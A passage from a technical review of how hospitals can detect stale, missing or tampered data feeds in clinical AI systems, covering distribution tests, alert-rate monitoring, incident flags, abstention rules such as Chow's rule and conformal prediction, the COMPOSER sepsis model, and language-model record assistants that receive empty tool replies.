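Message counts can look normal while the data are old, for example when a restarted interface resends yesterday's results. The software therefore needs to compare the time of the newest measurement with the current time. The model Poddar and colleagues describe for detecting deterioration on general wards allowed a maximum delay of about 15 minutes.

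A clinical AI can detect a stopped feed by checking the age of the newest value for each patient and for the whole ward. One patient's vital signs may be six hours old because nurses measure them every six hours, but if nobody on the ward has a newer reading, the feed has probably stopped. This check takes little computation and catches both missing and stale data, but only if the timestamps are correct. They may be wrong if staff entered readings late or someone tampered with the data.

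Format checks confirm that each message has a known patient number, test code and unit, and a physically possible value. They would catch a D-dimer result without a unit, but not a false lactate result that looks normal. These checks are most useful when someone changes another system. The hospital in Bern that runs BEACON moved to a new data management system in 2024, and *A global log for medical AI* reports that the move required a revised data mapping. After such a change, the software should count how many incoming codes the model still recognises.

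Comparing two sources takes more work, because it requires building a second connection and investigating mismatches, but it can be very sensitive. If the laboratory has released 60 results in the past hour and the model has received 45, then 15 are missing or delayed, and the comparison requires no assumption about normal rates. Poddar and colleagues' deterioration model took patients' locations from both the admission, discharge and transfer system and the automatic vital signs data. A disagreement between two such sources could reveal that one is out of date.

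Comparing sources can also expose tampering if the intruder has changed only one of them. The sources must be independent, since a database copied from the EHR will contain the same false value. Signed messages give stronger proof for individual results, within the limits described earlier.

### Testing the input distribution

A distribution test compares recent values with a reference set from a period when the feed was working. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a common choice for numerical inputs. For every possible value x, it calculates the share of results at or below x in each set. Its statistic, D, is the largest difference between the two shares:

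D = max |F_reference(x) − F_recent(x)|

Suppose that half of the lactate results go missing and the software replaces them with 0.7, the normal value that one commercial score uses. With invented reference data, the shares would be:

| Lactate at or below | Reference results | Recent results | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 mmol/L | 10% | 55% | 45 points |
| 1.0 mmol/L | 25% | 62.5% | 37.5 points |
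| 2.0 mmol/L | 70% | 85% | 15 points |
| 4.0 mmol/L | 90% | 95% | 5 points |

Here D is 0.45. With n reference results and m recent ones, the threshold for significance at the 5% level is approximately

1.36 × √((n + m) / (nm))

For 1,000 reference results and 50 recent ones, the threshold is 0.20, so the test raises an alarm. If the software had replaced only one result in ten, D would be about 0.09, and the test would need about 300 recent results to detect it, which a small hospital might take days to collect.

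A 5% significance level is also too loose for routine use. Testing one input every hour would raise more than one false alarm a day on average. When there are many inputs, the Bonferroni correction reduces false alarms by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. For 25 inputs, the level falls to 0.2% and the threshold in the example rises to 0.27. The threshold formula also assumes independent results, but several lactates may come from the same patient, which makes false alarms more common than the formula predicts.

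Some serious faults hardly affect D. Altering one lactate value out of 50 changes it by at most 0.02, and swapping two patients' results does not change it. Yesterday's values usually have much the same distribution as today's, so the test can miss a frozen feed. It can also raise an alarm when every value is correct, if diverted ambulances have changed the mix of patients, as in San Diego.

The best-known benchmark for these tests, *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), is old and used images instead of hospital data. It simulated shifts in sets of handwritten digits and everyday objects by adding noise, rotating images or removing examples of one class. The best method overall applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the outputs of an image classifier instead of to the images. It detected 47% of the simulated shifts with 100 images and 79% with 10,000.

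With 100 images, the method detected 64% of shifts that affected every image, but only 25% of those that affected one image in ten. A hospital can do the equivalent by testing for shifts in the distribution of its model's risk scores. This replaces many tests with one and focuses on changes that affect the output.

Not every detected shift is harmful. Rabanser and colleagues' tests flagged a difference between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, but it did not make the classifier less accurate. The images that stood out were sixes drawn at a slightly different angle. Rabanser and colleagues also state that their approach does not defend against worst-case attacks, in which someone designs the change to escape detection.

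Some evidence from hospital records links shifts in a model's inputs to changes in its performance. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, studied 239,246 admissions from 2008 to 2019 in MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital. They built models to predict deaths in hospital from each year's data and tested each model on all the other years. In both the inputs and the models' performance, the years split into an early and a late group around the switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10, two versions of the standard diagnosis codes. The split remained even though the researchers had merged the codes into broader categories that both versions share.

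The study somewhat overstates its evidence that such shifts are an early indicator of performance changes. Two series of 12 yearly points that each change once at about the same time will show a significant association, whatever the cause. The database also disguises admission dates, so some admissions may be in the wrong year. The result supports checking a model after a coding change, but it can't show that a distribution test would give useful warning in the first hours of an outage.

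### Estimating performance without outcomes

Worse predictions would be the most direct evidence of a problem, but hospitals often learn the outcomes too late. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) lists missing or delayed outcomes as an obstacle to real-time monitoring. A sepsis diagnosis code, for example, may not exist until after the patient has gone home.

Software can instead estimate a model's accuracy from its own risk scores. If the scores are well calibrated, an alert at a 50% risk will be right half the time, and a decision not to alert at a 12% risk will be right 88% of the time. But a failed feed breaks the calibration this estimate depends on. When the teaching patient's blood results disappear and the software substitutes normal values, the calculated risk falls from 50% to 12%, and the model no longer alerts. The estimated chance that the model is right rises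 from 50% to 88%, so the monitor would report an improvement even though the model has missed the patient.

A separate set of models can check a clinical AI's output. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) describes an Ensemble Monitoring Model, which estimates the uncertainty of AI tools that detect bleeding in brain scans and gives clinicians a real-time signal. This could help with difficult scans, but models that all read the same damaged feed can produce the same wrong answer.

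In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that monitors should test separately for changes in the data and for loss of performance. They cite a review that found a plan for post-deployment surveillance in only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration.

The share of patients who trigger an alert is a cruder measure, but it is available immediately. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested models for sepsis, delirium and kidney injury on several years of records from two German hospitals. In the group's earlier work, such models had performed almost as well in live use (average AUC 0.942) as on stored data (0.948).

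At one hospital, the share of patients with a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021. The share who had sepsis was 1.7% in both years, and the AUC fell only from 0.963 to 0.956. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the 45% increase in the alert rate. The rate probably rose because each patient's record contained more and more observations. At the other hospital, the sepsis alert rate hardly changed, so a normal range from one site may not suit another.

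The 2024 study simulated live use with past records and measured changes over years, not hours. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues also cite a hospital that shut down a sepsis model during the COVID-19 pandemic after its alert rate more than doubled.

### The incident flag

An incident flag is a setting that staff switch on when they know or suspect that data are unreliable. Each model reads the flag before it produces a score. The software costs little to build, but switching on the flag may take every model in the hospital out of use. With a separate flag for each feed, fewer models would go out of use when only the laboratory feed is affected.

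The flag can't replace automatic checks, because staff need time to discover an attack (almost two hours in Ireland). But it is the only check that lets staff act on a credible suspicion of tampering when the data look perfect. It should run on a separate system with separate passwords, so that intruders can't easily switch it off. A model that can't read the flag should treat it as on.

### How hospitals have found faults

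The best evidence on how hospitals discover faults comes from older decision-support software, which applies fixed rules instead of estimating risks. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four faults at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Two alerts had partly or completely stopped, and nobody recognised the problem for more than a year.

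One failed alert was a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead. Somebody had apparently added conditions about sex and smoking status to the rule by accident, without specifying which values should match, so the rule could never be true. Over 850 days, the hospital missed an estimated 176,708 alerts, or about 208 a day, although many would have been repeats for the same child. An automatic count of alerts would have exposed the fault almost immediately. Somebody later removed the conditions, again without documenting the change, and the alerts resumed. The researchers discovered the gap afterwards by plotting the history of all 201 active alerts.

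Researchers had started plotting alert counts after one of them found a fault by chance. In November 2009, the internal code for amiodarone, a heart drug, changed from 40 to 7099. Nobody updated the rule that reminded doctors to check the thyroid function of patients who had taken the drug for a year. Existing patients kept the old code, so the number of alerts declined slowly instead of dropping to zero. In February 2013, a researcher tried to demonstrate the alert on test patients, and it failed to appear. By then the hospital had missed an estimated 9,774 of 33,293 expected alerts. Such a slow decline could easily go unnoticed in a message count, but a format check could have flagged the unfamiliar code on the first day.

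The other two faults produced too many alerts, and users complained almost at once. After a software upgrade, the system produced 1.24 million alerts instead of the expected 381,000, including one suggesting a mammogram for a two-month-old boy. In the other case, a server restarted and a drug-classification service began returning an empty list of antiplatelet drugs, the class that includes aspirin. The alert software accepted the empty list and recommended antiplatelet drugs for patients already taking them. The fault took 19 days to fix and caused about 69,600 extra alerts.

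The empty list closely resembles a failed data feed, because the connection worked and the software treated missing data as a "no". Users noticed only because the rule produced an alert when a drug was absent. If the rule had required the drug to be present, as a bleeding warning for patients on aspirin would, the same fault would have prevented the alert.

Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors responsible for hospitals' clinical software, and 27 had experienced at least one malfunction. User reports had revealed faults at 24 sites, ongoing testing at nine, and performance reports at six. The sample was small and not representative, but the pattern is worrying because users are much better at noticing absurd alerts than missing ones.

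*Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine later cases that support this. In one, an alert suggested treatment for smokers who were not receiving any. It failed for patients who used a nasal spray for dry eyes, because the spray contains varenicline, a drug that also helps people stop smoking. One of the researchers discovered the fault after seeing a Facebook advertisement for the spray. In contrast, users' angry comments revealed an alert that wrongly recommended blood tests for patients on cyclosporine eye drops.

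In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 1,500 alerts that interrupt users at Mayo Clinic, with data from January to June 2023. They plotted the frequency of the alerts that users most often overrode and looked for points where it at least doubled or halved. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides, and three of those had become sharply more frequent.

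One of the three alerts warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions did not match the infection. A panel of more than 30 experts was unfamiliar with it, and technical staff found no error in its logic. Interviews suggested that the cause was a change in practice, because the hospital had recently stopped requiring everyone to wear masks. A count can therefore reveal a real change even when the software and its data have no fault. The screening started from alerts that users had overridden, so it would have missed any alert that had stopped completely.

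Hospitals can also use counts to find alerts that have stopped firing. *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm* describes a shingles vaccination model whose developers logged alert volumes daily and reviewed them weekly. A weekly review is reasonable for gradual changes but much too slow for an outage. Before clinicians depend on a model, developers can learn its normal alert rates by running it silently, as the Stanford team behind *DEPLOYR* did with 12 models in the live record system.

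The monitor can fail too. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (2025) gives the example of a building's heating and ventilation system whose monitoring logs silently stopped after updates. In Boston, the log of rule changes had a fault, so Wright and colleagues had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened to the lead alert. A monitor should therefore send its own heartbeat signal to a separate system, preferably one that an attack on the hospital's servers would not disable.

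### One patient or the whole feed

A potassium of 7.5 mmol/L in one patient may be an emergency or the result of a damaged blood sample. Either way, someone should call the clinician and repeat the test. If ten patients on different wards have a potassium of 7.5 within an hour, a faulty analyser is a more likely explanation, and someone should call the laboratory.

No single check is good at detecting both a fault across many patients and an abnormal result in one. Rabanser and colleagues note that their tests compare groups and can't determine whether any one example is abnormal. Checks on individual patients, such as conformal prediction (a method that can reject a single uncertain prediction), can miss an outage because each patient's old or substituted values may look ordinary. The fault becomes obvious only when many patients are compared. The most useful groups to compare are patients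 who share a ward, an analyser or an interface, because equipment faults affect those patients together.

When one patient has an odd value, the software should issue a warning about that patient and keep running. It should not automatically discard the value, because extreme values often belong to the sickest patients. When the feed itself has a fault, the software should send one alarm to the IT team and the affected wards, and mark the input as unavailable for every patient who depends on it. Otherwise, clinicians might receive hundreds of separate warnings while nobody repairs the link.

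The strength of the evidence should determine how much the software does automatically. It can act immediately on expired values or a silence far too long to be chance. A failed distribution test or a change in the alert rate can have innocent causes, so a person should normally investigate first. If staff have good reason to suspect tampering, they should set the incident flag without waiting for statistical evidence, which may never appear.

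Responses to a failing feed should be planned before an alarm goes off. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) argues that monitoring is insufficient without a fallback method. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes monitoring plans at Stanford Health Care that specify what to measure, when to review it, who must act and what they should do. For a data feed, the plan should name someone who can respond at night, when low message counts are hardest to interpret.

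## Abstaining from a prediction

A prediction model whose laboratory feed has failed doesn't have to produce a score. It can abstain, which means declining to give a prediction and displaying a notice to that effect, such as "No sepsis score: laboratory results unavailable since 02:10". Abstention is different from three other outputs:

- A low score is a prediction. It tells clinicians that the patient is probably well.
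- An error message reports a software fault, often without stating which patients it affects.
- Silence means that nothing appears on the screen. A nurse can't tell whether the model calculated a low risk, abstained or stopped running.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to abstain. In ambiguity rejection, the model abstains because its training data include many similar patients, some with the condition and some without. In novelty rejection, it abstains because the patient's data are unlike anything in its training data, which can happen when a sensor is broken. The classic rule for abstaining deals with ambiguity, but a failed feed is mainly a problem of novelty.

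### Chow's rule

The rule for when to abstain dates to 1957 work by C.-K. Chow, according to *Classification with Reject Option* (2025). *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives a general version, in which a classifier abstains when the expected loss of its best available decision exceeds the loss from abstaining.

Suppose that in the teaching model a missed case of sepsis costs 7, a false alarm costs 3, and abstaining costs 1 because a nurse then has to check the patient at the bedside. The units don't matter, only the ratios. For a patient with risk p, the expected losses are:

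- no alert: 7p
- alert: 3(1 − p)
- bedside check: 1

Without the option of a check, the teaching model's alert threshold is p = 30%, where the expected losses from alerting, 3(1 − p), and not alerting, 7p, are equal. A check has a loss of 1. When it is available, not alerting has the lowest expected loss only if 7p is below 1, which means p is below 14%. Alerting has the lowest expected loss only if 3(1 − p) is below 1, which means p is above 67%. Between 14% and 67%, the model abstains and a nurse checks the patient.

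Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) describe a simpler case in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, where both kinds of mistake have a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of c. The model then abstains when the risk is between c and 1 − c. They point out that the model doesn't need the exact risk, because the decision depends only on where the risk falls relative to these two boundaries. Small errors in the risk are therefore often harmless.

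An outage can cause a large error. The teaching patient's true risk is 50%, so the expected losses are 3.5 for no alert, 1.5 for an alert and 1 for a check, and the rule correctly selects a check. If both blood results disappear and the software substitutes normal values, the calculated risk is 12%. The expected loss of no alert then appears to be 0.8, less than the cost of a check, so the software neither alerts nor abstains. The actual expected loss of no alert is still 3.5, because the patient's true risk is still 50%.

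Both calculations are arithmetically correct, but the second starts from a wrong input. Hendrickx and colleagues note that Chow's rule assumes the model's probabilities are the true ones, which is optimistic even in normal operation.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a method for adding a guaranteed error rate to any model. It produces a set of possible answers instead of a single one, and the software can abstain if the set contains more than one answer. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most common version, shown here with invented numbers:

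1. Developers collect patients with known outcomes whose data they didn't use to build the model. Suppose there are 99.
2. They score how wrong the model was for each patient, as 1 minus the probability it gave to the true outcome. A patient who had sepsis and a calculated risk of 70% scores 0.3.
3. They choose an error rate, here 5%, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The cut-off is the score in position (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95. Suppose it is 0.80.
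4. For a new patient, the software keeps every outcome that would score 0.80 or less, which means every outcome with a calculated probability of at least 20%.

For the teaching patient at 50%, the set contains both "sepsis" and "no sepsis", so the software abstains. At the corrupted 12%, the set contains only "no sepsis".

The set is guaranteed to contain the true outcome for at least 95% of new patients, however bad the model is. This guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 99 old patients and the new one is equally likely. The new patient's score is then equally likely to take each of the 100 ranks, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95.

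The guarantee is an average over all patients. If only 5% of them have sepsis, software that always answered "no sepsis" would meet the guarantee while missing every case. Developers can avoid this by calibrating separately on patients with and without sepsis.

An outage breaks exchangeability because the 99 old patients had a working laboratory feed and the new patient doesn't. Half of patients with the teaching patient's four findings have sepsis. If the feed fails and the software gives them all a 12% risk, the answer "no sepsis" will be wrong for half of them.

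*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) presents a version of conformal prediction that loses much less accuracy when data drift, partly by giving more weight to some patients, such as recent ones. This suits gradual change, but in the first hours of an attack, a hospital knows the outcomes of few or no patients from the outage.

Missing data is a problem for conformal prediction even when every feed is working. *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values* (Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues, 2023) proves that the average guarantee holds for almost any method of filling gaps, but shows that the prediction sets are wrong too often for some patterns of missing data. For example, the sets could be right for 97% of patients with complete data but only 57% of those without blood results. If 95% of patients have complete data, the average is still 95%.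 If the laboratory feed then fails and no patient has blood results, the average could fall towards 57%.

One remedy is to hide the same values in the calibration data. A hospital could hide every blood result in its stored records and repeat the four steps. Patients with sepsis would then get lower risks and higher error scores, so the cut-off might rise from 0.80 to 0.90. The software would keep any outcome with a probability of at least 10%, so at a calculated risk of 12% it would keep both outcomes and abstain. This restores the guarantee if the outage removes results regardless of how ill patients are, and if the patients are like those in the stored records. An attack that diverts ambulances could violate the second condition.

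*Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (Fan, Park and colleagues, 2025) combines this masking with multiple imputation and a correction for why data are missing. *Beyond Imputation* (2026) warns that exact guarantees for every pattern of gaps can make prediction sets too large to be informative. In a hospital, the AI could then abstain for nearly every patient.

### COMPOSER

COMPOSER is a sepsis model that abstains when a patient's data look unfamiliar. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes its three modules.

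**Input module.** COMPOSER uses 40 clinical variables and updates them hourly. If there is no new value, it keeps the old one, and if there has never been a value, it uses the average. It then reduces the influence of old values with this formula:

weight = 2 × (1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−α²δ/24)))

Here δ is the age of the value in hours, and α is a number learned separately for each input. A new value has a weight of 1. If α is 1, the weight falls to 0.54 after a day and approaches zero after several days. The software has already rescaled each input so that its average is zero, so an old value gradually turns into an average one. This is more sensible than keeping the old value at full weight indefinitely, but in a long outage a dangerously high lactate would also come to look average.

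COMPOSER's conformal module compares the patient's data with two reference sets from the training data, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. For each set, it calculates the share of examples that are at least as unusual as the new patient. If this share is 5% or less for both sets, COMPOSER labels the patient "indeterminate". The module tests whether the inputs resemble the training data, while the four-step method above tests which outcomes are plausible.

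**Prediction module.** If the patient resembles either set closely enough, a neural network calculates the risk of sepsis.

Shashikumar and colleagues trained and tested COMPOSER on records of 515,720 patients from UC San Diego and Emory University. They divided the patients' stays into more than 6 million hourly windows. COMPOSER marked about 20% of the windows without sepsis as indeterminate, and about 8% of those with sepsis. It abstained more often in intensive care (25–28% of windows without sepsis) than in emergency departments (14–16%). Across the groups tested, a median of 1.1% of patients with sepsis received no score at any point in their stay.

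These rates are well above the 5% that the cut-off might suggest. The researchers selected the reference examples partly by how many values each was missing and how well the model performed on it, so the sets don't represent all patients and the usual guarantee doesn't strictly apply.

COMPOSER produced 77–85% fewer false alarms than the comparison models. At Emory, which had supplied no training data, its false alarm rate in intensive care was 0.043 per patient-hour, against 0.296 for a simpler neural network. In a 20-bed unit, that is about one false alarm an hour instead of six. But the simpler network also lacked COMPOSER's weighting of old values, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of abstaining. Both models also had almost the same share of correct alarms (24.3% and 23.0%), which is hard to reconcile with such a large drop in false alarms unless the researchers calculated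 the two measures differently.

Shashikumar and colleagues admit that it is "not readily obvious" how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from a low-risk one. They suggest dividing these patients by risk score and by how much data is missing, with a recommendation for each group, such as ordering more blood tests. Ordering more tests wouldn't help if the laboratory couldn't deliver the results.

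COMPOSER went live in two emergency departments at UC San Diego in December 2022. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) studied 6,217 patients with sepsis, 5,065 before the launch and 1,152 in the five months after. In-hospital mortality was 9.5% after the launch. A statistical model of earlier trends predicted 11.4% without COMPOSER, so the estimated effect is a reduction of 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5).

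This is encouraging, but the study wasn't randomised and had no comparison hospital over the same months. Mortality before the launch was 10.3%, so the raw fall was only 0.8 points. The rest of the estimate depends on the prediction that mortality would otherwise have risen. The improvement was significant at only one of the two departments.

Neither study tested COMPOSER during an outage or compared it with a version that never abstains. The "before" period included the 2021 ransomware attack on Scripps, which sent extra patients to neighbouring San Diego hospitals, but COMPOSER was not yet in use. In the deployed system, nurses receive an alert only if the score is above a threshold, and Boussina and colleagues describe no notice for indeterminate patients. A nurse would therefore apparently see no alert whether COMPOSER had calculated a low risk or abstained.

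### Does uncertainty rise when inputs fail?

Many systems abstain when the model's uncertainty is high. This works only if losing data makes the measured uncertainty rise. In *Repeated-Measure Leakage, Distribution Shift, and Reliability under Partial Observation*, Subramanian (2026) tested this on sensor recordings of footstep force from 165 people, some with Parkinson's disease. Several models used 1.28 seconds of data to predict a short stretch of the signal that followed.

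Subramanian then hid half of the input and filled the gap with average values. The error roughly tripled in three of the neural networks. For one of them, a transformer, it rose from 0.176 to 0.611.

Subramanian measured uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a model several times with random parts switched off and calculates how much the predictions vary. The transformer's variance fell by more than half, from 0.0295 to 0.0136, when it should have risen with the error. Variance also fell in a GRU, another type of network for data that change over time.

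Subramanian doesn't give a detailed explanation, but a simple linear model suggests one. Suppose the prediction is a sum of inputs x, each multiplied by a weight w, and that the average of every input is zero. If dropout switches off inputs at random, the variance of the predictions is

k × (w₁²x₁² + w₂²x₂² + …)

where k depends on the share of inputs switched off. Filling a gap with the average sets that x to zero, so its term disappears from the sum. Switching off an input that is already zero changes nothing, and the repeated predictions agree more closely. The real uncertainty has increased, because the missing value could have been high or low. If half of the inputs go missing, the measured variance falls by about half, which is close to the transformer's result. Real networks are more complicated, so that match may be partly luck.

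The teaching model has the same flaw, since it appears more certain at the corrupted 12% than at the true 50%.

An abstention rule based on this kind of uncertainty can be almost useless. Even with complete data, the correlation between uncertainty and error within each person averaged only 0.08 for the transformer and 0.12 for the GRU. When the models made predictions only for the 50% of cases with the lowest uncertainty, the GRU's error fell slightly, from 0.200 to 0.183, while the transformer's rose from 0.179 to 0.182.

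The study was limited to footstep data with artificial gaps, rather than hospital records, and to one measure of uncertainty. In a third type of network, the variance did not fall in the same way. But results from real patient records are also discouraging. *Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020) tested many measures of uncertainty on groups of patients unlike those in the training data, and almost none convincingly identified these patients. Language models often fail to abstain too. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), a model abstained in only 5 of 38 cases where reviewers thought a clinician would.

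Hendrickx and colleagues give a more general reason. Most prediction models, including logistic regression, learn how likely an outcome is for given inputs but not how common those inputs are, so they can't recognise an unfamiliar combination.

### Rules based on the inputs

A separate program, which Hendrickx and colleagues call a separated rejector, can check the inputs before they reach the model and withhold the score if necessary. It works with any model, including one bought from a vendor, and staff can easily see why it abstained. A rule for data feeds can be as simple as "abstain if the laboratory feed is down or a vital sign is past its maximum age". The program must see the data before any software fills in missing values, because a substituted lactate of 0.7 looks like a measured one.

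The table applies this rule and Chow's rule to the teaching patient, whose true risk is 50% in every row.

| State of the data | Calculated risk | Chow's rule | Input rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four values correct | 50% | Abstain, bedside check | Allow the score |
| Both blood results missing, normal values substituted | 12% | No alert, no check | Abstain |
| Vital signs frozen since yesterday | 12% | No alert, no check | Abstain |
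| Lactate changed to a normal value | 23% | Abstain, bedside check | Allow the score |

Each rule catches cases that the other misses, so it makes sense to abstain when either rule's condition is met. Catching the tampered lactate was partly luck, though. If the intruder had also changed the white cell count, the risk would be 12% and both rules would miss the tampering.

An input rule can also be too strict. Many patients have no lactate result because nobody ordered the test, and a model that abstained for all of them would be of little use. The rule should apply when a feed has failed or an expected result is overdue, not whenever a field is empty.

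Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, proved that the best rule for a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar data adds the two concerns together. The model should abstain when

expected loss + D × (π / (1 − π)) × g > cost of abstaining

Here π is the proportion of unfamiliar data, D is the extra loss from making a prediction on such data instead of abstaining, and g is how many times as common the patient's inputs are in unfamiliar data as in normal data.

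Suppose that 5% of patients with the teaching patient's vital signs normally lack both blood results. In a complete laboratory outage, every patient with those vital signs lacks both, so g is 20. If D is 1 and the feed is down 1% of the time, the left-hand side is 0.83 + 0.20 = 1.03, just enough for the model to abstain. If the feed is down only 0.1% of the time, the left-hand side is 0.85 and the model gives its misleading score.

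The rule must therefore use information about the feed as well as the patient. If a missed heartbeat signal from the feed raises the probability of an outage to 50%, the added term becomes 20, and the model abstains regardless of the score. In a test on synthetic data, Franc, Prusa and Paplham found that a measure of the model's uncertainty alone could not keep out enough unfamiliar cases without rejecting too many familiar ones. The combined rule met both requirements, and its error rate on the cases it accepted was 13.3%, compared with 15.7% for a rule based only on the inputs. Hospitals don't know π or g precisely, so a fixed rule for known feed failures is probably safer than a finely tuned formula.

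### How clinicians respond to abstention

Calculations like these assume that when a model abstains, clinicians decide as they would without it. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and chose treatments for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. An AI model estimated the likelihood of each condition. For some clinicians, the software hid the predictions that were wrong, along with a few correct ones, and displayed the message "the model defers to you".

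| For the conditions with mostly wrong predictions | No AI | AI predictions shown | AI abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatments, among patients without the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments, among patients with the condition | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the wrong predictions eliminated the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Some clinicians may have read the message as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool at work and by 2 points among those who had. That comparison was exploratory, and the group that had used such a tool also included more doctors and older clinicians.

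The experiment used written cases in which the model abstained on some conditions and gave predictions for others. The clinicians may have focused on the conditions that still had a score. If a feed fails and every score disappears, the effect could be smaller, because clinicians would have no remaining predictions to distract them. Even so, "indeterminate" is a risky label. A notice that gives the reason, such as missing laboratory results, should be harder to mistake for good news.

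### Mass abstention

A model's answer rate is the share of cases in which it gives a prediction. In normal operation, lowering it usually improves accuracy, because the model can skip the hardest cases. In an outage, the answer rate can fall to zero within minutes, just as staff are switching to paper and phoning for results.

Suppose a hospital has 200 patients and its model normally abstains for 15% of them. If each abstention leads to a ten-minute bedside check, one round of checks takes 5 hours of staff time. If the laboratory feed fails and the model abstains for everyone, a round takes about 33 hours. Staff can't do this, so they will probably start ignoring the abstention notices.

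Chow's rule doesn't solve the problem, because it treats each patient separately and assumes that a check always costs the same. If a check costs c, the model abstains between c/7 and 1 − c/3. Busy staff make each check more expensive, which narrows that range:

| Cost of a bedside check | Range of risks in which the model abstains |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14% to 67% |
| 1.5 | 21% to 50% |
| 2 | 29% to 33% |
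| 2.1 or more | None |

If a hospital updated the penalty for abstaining to match conditions during an outage, the model would never abstain, even though its scores are least reliable then. Setting a minimum answer rate causes the same problem. Franc, Prusa and Voracek describe a model that must answer a fixed share of cases with as few errors as possible. This is reasonable when the data are sound, but in an outage it would force the model to give scores based on missing or expired values. A shortage of nurses is a reason to check fewer patients, but it doesn't make the model's scores more accurate.

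Mass abstention is at least easy to detect. With 200 patients and a normal abstention rate of 15%, a hospital should expect 30 abstentions, with a standard deviation of about 5 if patients are independent. Sixty abstentions in an hour would be very unlikely by chance. Shashikumar and colleagues suggest using weekly or monthly rates of indeterminate results to decide when to update a model, but a hospital that wants to catch an outage would have to count indeterminate results every hour.

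When the count jumps, the software should replace the separate requests with one notice about the feed. Nurses can then return to their usual observation schedule and prioritize the patients who look most ill.

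## Language-model assistants working from an incomplete record

A prediction model receives a fixed list of inputs, so software can check each one before the model runs. A language-model assistant instead chooses what to look up. It uses tools, which are small programs that search the record's notes, laboratory results or drug lists, and writes an answer from whatever they return.

Scout is a language-model assistant that searches electronic health records at Duke University's hospitals. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2,635 users gave it 80,465 tasks in 11 months. Scout attaches a citation to each claim, so a doctor can open the note or result behind it. The citations protect well against invented facts, and a manual review of 187 claims in an earlier trial found none. They protect less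 well against omissions, because a missing result leaves nothing to cite.

Missing results are also harder to see in prose. A results table has an empty row where the lactate should be, but a summary that leaves out the lactate still reads as complete.

### Empty replies and failed queries

Suppose a doctor about to prescribe penicillin asks the assistant whether the patient has any drug allergies. The assistant's search tool returns a success code and an empty list. Perhaps nobody has recorded this patient's allergies, or the tool searched the wrong place. The allergy system may also be down, and software between it and the tool may have turned the failure into an empty list.

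If the allergy data is missing, "The patient has no known drug allergies" would be a bad answer. That is also what the assistant should write when a nurse has asked the patient and recorded that there are none, so the doctor can't tell the two situations apart.

A good answer would be "I can't confirm this patient's allergies. The allergy list came back empty, and the allergy system has sent no updates since 02:10. Please ask the patient or family before giving penicillin." The assistant can write this only if the tool returns the time of the last update.

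A query can also fail while every system is working. Ye and Dang (2026), in *SilentProbe*, searched a commercial database for people by job title. The term "vp" produced 28,417 results and "vice_president" produced none, because the database didn't use that term. Both replies had the same success code. In a hospital, a search for "penicillin" could miss an allergy that staff had recorded as "amoxicillin", a drug in the same family.

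An assistant can also treat a partial reply from a tool as complete. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) gives the example of a tool that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the assistant then describes as "the records". If a tool did this for a patient with a long stay and listed the oldest results first, the assistant would miss the newest ones.

### How models respond when a tool fails

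Researchers have studied this question by creating artificial gaps in the data, usually one query at a time and often outside medicine. No published experiment appears to reproduce a real hospital outage.

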